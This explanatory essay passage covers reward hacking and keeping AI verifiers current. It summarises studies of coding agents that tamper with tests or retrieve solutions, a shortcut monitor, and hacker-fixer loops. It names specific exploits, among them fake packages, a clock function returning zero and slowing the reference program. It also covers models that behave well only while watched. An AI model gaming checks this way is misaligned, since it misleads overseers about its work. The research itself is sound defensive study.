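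Hiding a requirement also makes it harder to obey, and people value predictable law partly because it lets them plan. An honest customer whose refund fails a secret test can't tell what to correct, and Levmore's investors can't tell how long to wait. Publishing the requirement and hiding only the cases used to test it does less damage. Bentham's candidates knew the syllabus but not the questions, and agents in *SpecBench* could read in the specifications that users would combine the features, although most of the visible tests never combined them.

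## Does it help to keep updating the checker?

A rule writer who can't keep a check secret can still change it after agents have learned it. The refund shop could install a new program every few months, and an agent that had mastered the old one would have to start again. But each new program may have its own faults, and the owner has to notice that the old one is failing before losing much money.

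### Pursuing an incomplete goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a fixed objective is bound to do harm. In their model, a designer values several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an AI system's objective. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. If these have the values *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, the total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents as

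*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Because of the squares, each further gain in an attribute is harder to achieve than the last. The objective includes only ad revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose both start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Ad revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Score on the objective | Total value |
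|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below where it began.

The loss is limited here only because nothing can fall below zero. The main theorem says that for any level of value *u*, however low, a system that pushes an incomplete objective to its limit will bring the total down to *u* or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that more of any attribute is better and uses up resources. It also requires the set of states *s* with

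*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

to be compact for every *u*, where *U*(*s*) is the total value and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 means that there are enough resources for that state. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than *u*. This rules out a world in which ever more ad revenue could make up for any loss of well-being.

Many real losses are limited. For example, the refund shop can't lose more money than it has. The theorem also describes where endless optimization leads but not how soon the harm begins, and in the example the first half of the process improved things.

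### What regular updates change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the designer replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in ad revenue before the first update. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

Updates do help if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the ones in the objective. The designer should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

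(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

which is the value gained for each unit of resources spent on attribute *i*. In the example this equals 1/(2*sᵢ*), or 1/2 for ad revenue at the start and 1/14 for well-being. Moving resources toward ad revenue and engagement therefore helps until all four attributes reach 5, when their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. In more complicated cases, the designer keeps changing which attributes the objective includes. The total value rises at every step, provided the system changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.

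Unlike most rule writers, this designer can always see the whole state of the world and knows how much they value it. Their only limitation is that they can't put everything into the objective at once. European regulators could not have updated their emissions test this way using only the official figures. They first needed drivers' fuel records to show that those figures were wrong.

### Training with a monitor that changes

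*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes the fullest recent case for constantly updating the checker. The team argues that people can't fully say what they want from a program until they see one that gets it wrong. Every checker therefore tests for an approximation of what people want, and training leads the agent toward cases where the two differ. More capable agents find more of these cases, so the team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as agents improve.

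The team also cites the theorem by Skalse and colleagues and calls reward hacking inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. A sound proof checker may be an exception, at least for tasks whose whole purpose someone can write down.

A better verifier would reduce the need for updates, but good ones take a lot of resources. The Qwen Team says unit tests take few resources and are fairly hard to fool, but cover little of what people want. AI judges cover more but are easier to fool, and human experts are too slow for training. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots in *No Free Checker* and found a similar pattern, with high scores becoming less informative about the task as verdicts take fewer resources and become more frequent.

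In its main experiment, the team trained a coding agent on problems from public software projects. The researchers had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The agent still retrieved an existing solution in about 4% of attempts, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, so tampering no longer seemed to help.

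The researchers then added a monitor that examined the agent's commands, network use and edits, and lowered the reward when they matched a known shortcut. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer checked a sample of attempts for new shortcuts. The researchers added the recurring ones to the monitor before training continued.

| Benchmark | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut |
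|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% |

In each cell, the first figure is for training without the monitor and the second is for training with it. Adding the two columns gives an overall pass rate of about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor, which cheated more.

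The researchers used the same monitor in training and to count shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed counted as clean work. Training against a monitor can also teach an agent to hide what it is doing. The researchers didn't test a monitor that stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is better evidence for monitoring than for updating the monitor.

In another experiment, the team changed the information the checker received. When AI judges graded web pages from screenshots and source code, the agent learned to write longer and longer code. The team also tried a judge that graded each page from recordings of software clicking and typing through it. The agent trained with this judge scored higher on the test tasks, and the length of its code stayed stable. Padding the source code no longer helped because the score depended on how the page behaved.

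### Attack, repair, confirm

The Qwen Team's reviewer looked for shortcuts that the agent had already used. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) instead had AI models attack verifiers.

The researchers first checked how many verifiers needed repair. Three leading models tried to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work or seeing the verifiers' code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. The models were told to cheat, so this figure shows how many tasks an agent could exploit, not how often agents do so unprompted.

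Many tasks had several gaps in their checks. In one task, the agent had to set up a simulated computer display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty software packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. Blocking one of these tricks would have left the other two still usable.

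The researchers therefore repaired verifiers in a loop, with a different AI agent for each step:

1. A hacker gets up to three tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. If every try fails, the loop stops.
2. A fixer reads the successful attack and changes the verifier to block it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the researchers' software undoes the repair and tells the fixer what went wrong.

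The loop then repeats, up to ten times for each task. Without the solver, the fixer could stop every attack by rejecting everything.

Fixers working on different tasks could also share repairs, which helps when many tasks use the same code. In KernelBench, for example, the tasks are to write fast programs for graphics chips, and one verifier times them all. An agent could replace the clock function with one that always returned zero, which made any program look infinitely fast. Without sharing, a fixer would have to rediscover the repair for every task.

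### How far the repairs held

A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models that couldn't see the code. In some attacks the model received a description of a publicly reported exploit, and in others it had to find its own.

| | KernelBench | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on reported exploits that worked | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
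| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks that worked | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks that worked | 61% → 0% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench result is narrower than it looks because all 100 tasks use the same verifier, which gave the loop many chances to repair one program. The final version of the verifier tested for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first. The 77 Terminal Bench tasks have more varied verifiers, and a repair for one often doesn't help another. After the repairs, at least one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's three attacks still succeeded on 30% of these tasks, down from 56%.

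The loop also stopped more of the attacks that models invented than of those that people had reported. That may be good enough for training, where the attacker is an AI agent much like the hacker, but the loop offers less protection against a person who wants to cheat on a public benchmark.

Letting the hacker read the verifier's code made a large difference. KernelBench calculates an agent's speedup as

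time taken by a reference program / time taken by the agent's program.

A hacker that could read the code slowed down the reference program by making it do useless work, instead of speeding up its own program. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. No agent found this trick in 49 attempts without the code.

When the hacker could not see the verifier's code and repairs were not shared, the KernelBench loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker had no new attacks to try. More than half of the attacks based on reported exploits still worked, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as before. With access to the code alone, only 2% of Gemini's attacks based on reported exploits worked, and with shared repairs alone, 6% did. A developer can therefore benefit from hiding a verifier's code from the agent in training while showing it to the model that looks for faults.

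Repairing the verifier doesn't help if the evidence it needs isn't available. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The refund program had the same problem with split payments.

### New versions, new mistakes

Repairs often make a verifier reject good work. In the KernelBench run, the researchers saved computing time by using one stored solution in place of an AI solver. That solution didn't use the standard function for loading custom code, even though the task instructions recommended it. When the fixers blocked this function to stop certain attacks, the stored solution still passed, so nobody noticed the problem. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution by the stronger models.

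The table gives the results after a further correction, in which a fixer loosened the verifier after the researchers showed it some honest solutions that had failed. Loosening can reopen old gaps. Before this correction, the version from the fifth round accepted no honest work. Afterward, it let through 61% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks, although an earlier version had let through only 2%.

A good repair can also be undone. In round 11, one fixer tested its own work, found that it had blocked the standard function, and corrected the mistake. In the next two rounds, it imported shared repairs from other tasks, which brought the mistake back.

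The Terminal Bench run did use an AI solver, but one honest solution can't represent all honest solutions. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical program, and the fixer added a check against a reference calculation. The check caught agents that had faked success, but it also rejected some that had solved the problem by a different valid method. Across the benchmark, honest passes fell by 11 percentage points.

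The Qwen Team also found that adding rules can make a checker worse. The team revised the instructions for an AI judge that grades whole software projects, and measured how often it picked the best of up to four projects. Early revisions told the judge to run the code instead of only reading it, and not to repair a project before grading it. Its success rate rose from 58% to 67% over the first four versions. The fifth version added long lists of forbidden commands and procedures, and the rate fell to 60%. There were only about 100 tasks, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but most of the other measures also got worse with the fifth version.

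### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Replacing a whole test is more disruptive than repairing one. For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 software problems, was a standard measure of how well AI models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the selection, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Other tests covered features that nobody had asked for.

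That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. Every model OpenAI tested could repeat details of some task descriptions or solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Better tests wouldn't have fixed this, because a model that remembers a correct solution would still pass them.

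OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, leading models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The top score was higher than the roughly 70% of problems that were sound, so the top model must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests that were too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another organization, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

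Each replacement also interrupts the record of progress. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard from the old benchmark to the new one, which has 731 problems in several programming languages instead of 500 in one. A 60% score on the new benchmark therefore can't be compared with 60% on the old one.

Running both the old and new tests for a while reduces this problem. German drivers' records from 2018 include cars approved under each emissions test, so researchers could see how much of the change came from the test. The comparison is easier with software. Zhong and colleagues collected their attacks and honest solutions once, then ran them against every version of the KernelBench verifier, so any difference in the results came from the verifier and not from the agents.

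### Does variety teach a broader lesson?

An agent that trains against many checkers, or many versions of one, can't rely on a single trick. It may learn to do the work properly or to find out what each checker rewards.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for such questions, describing which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. They predict that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly.

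Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them can earn rewards in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, that falls to ten. An agent that works out what each grader rewards can use that approach in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds of task there are.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires increasing the variety by a roughly constant factor to get the same result.

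Solving tasks honestly also works in many settings, so variety should favor it too. Honest work and reward-seeking earn different rewards only where a grader scores something else above good work. Variety is therefore most likely to favor reward-seeking when many of the checkers are faulty.

Good behavior doesn't show which strategy an agent has learned. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a test but doesn't, because it expects a grader to catch it. Frequent updates could produce many agents like this, which behave well only while they think someone might be checking.

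The evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one training run of OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or how developers train it.

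Neither study compared a fixed checker with one that changed. The risk also depends on whether the agent is trained against each updated checker. If a developer uses the updated checker only to measure finished agents, the agents earn no reward for adapting to each new version.
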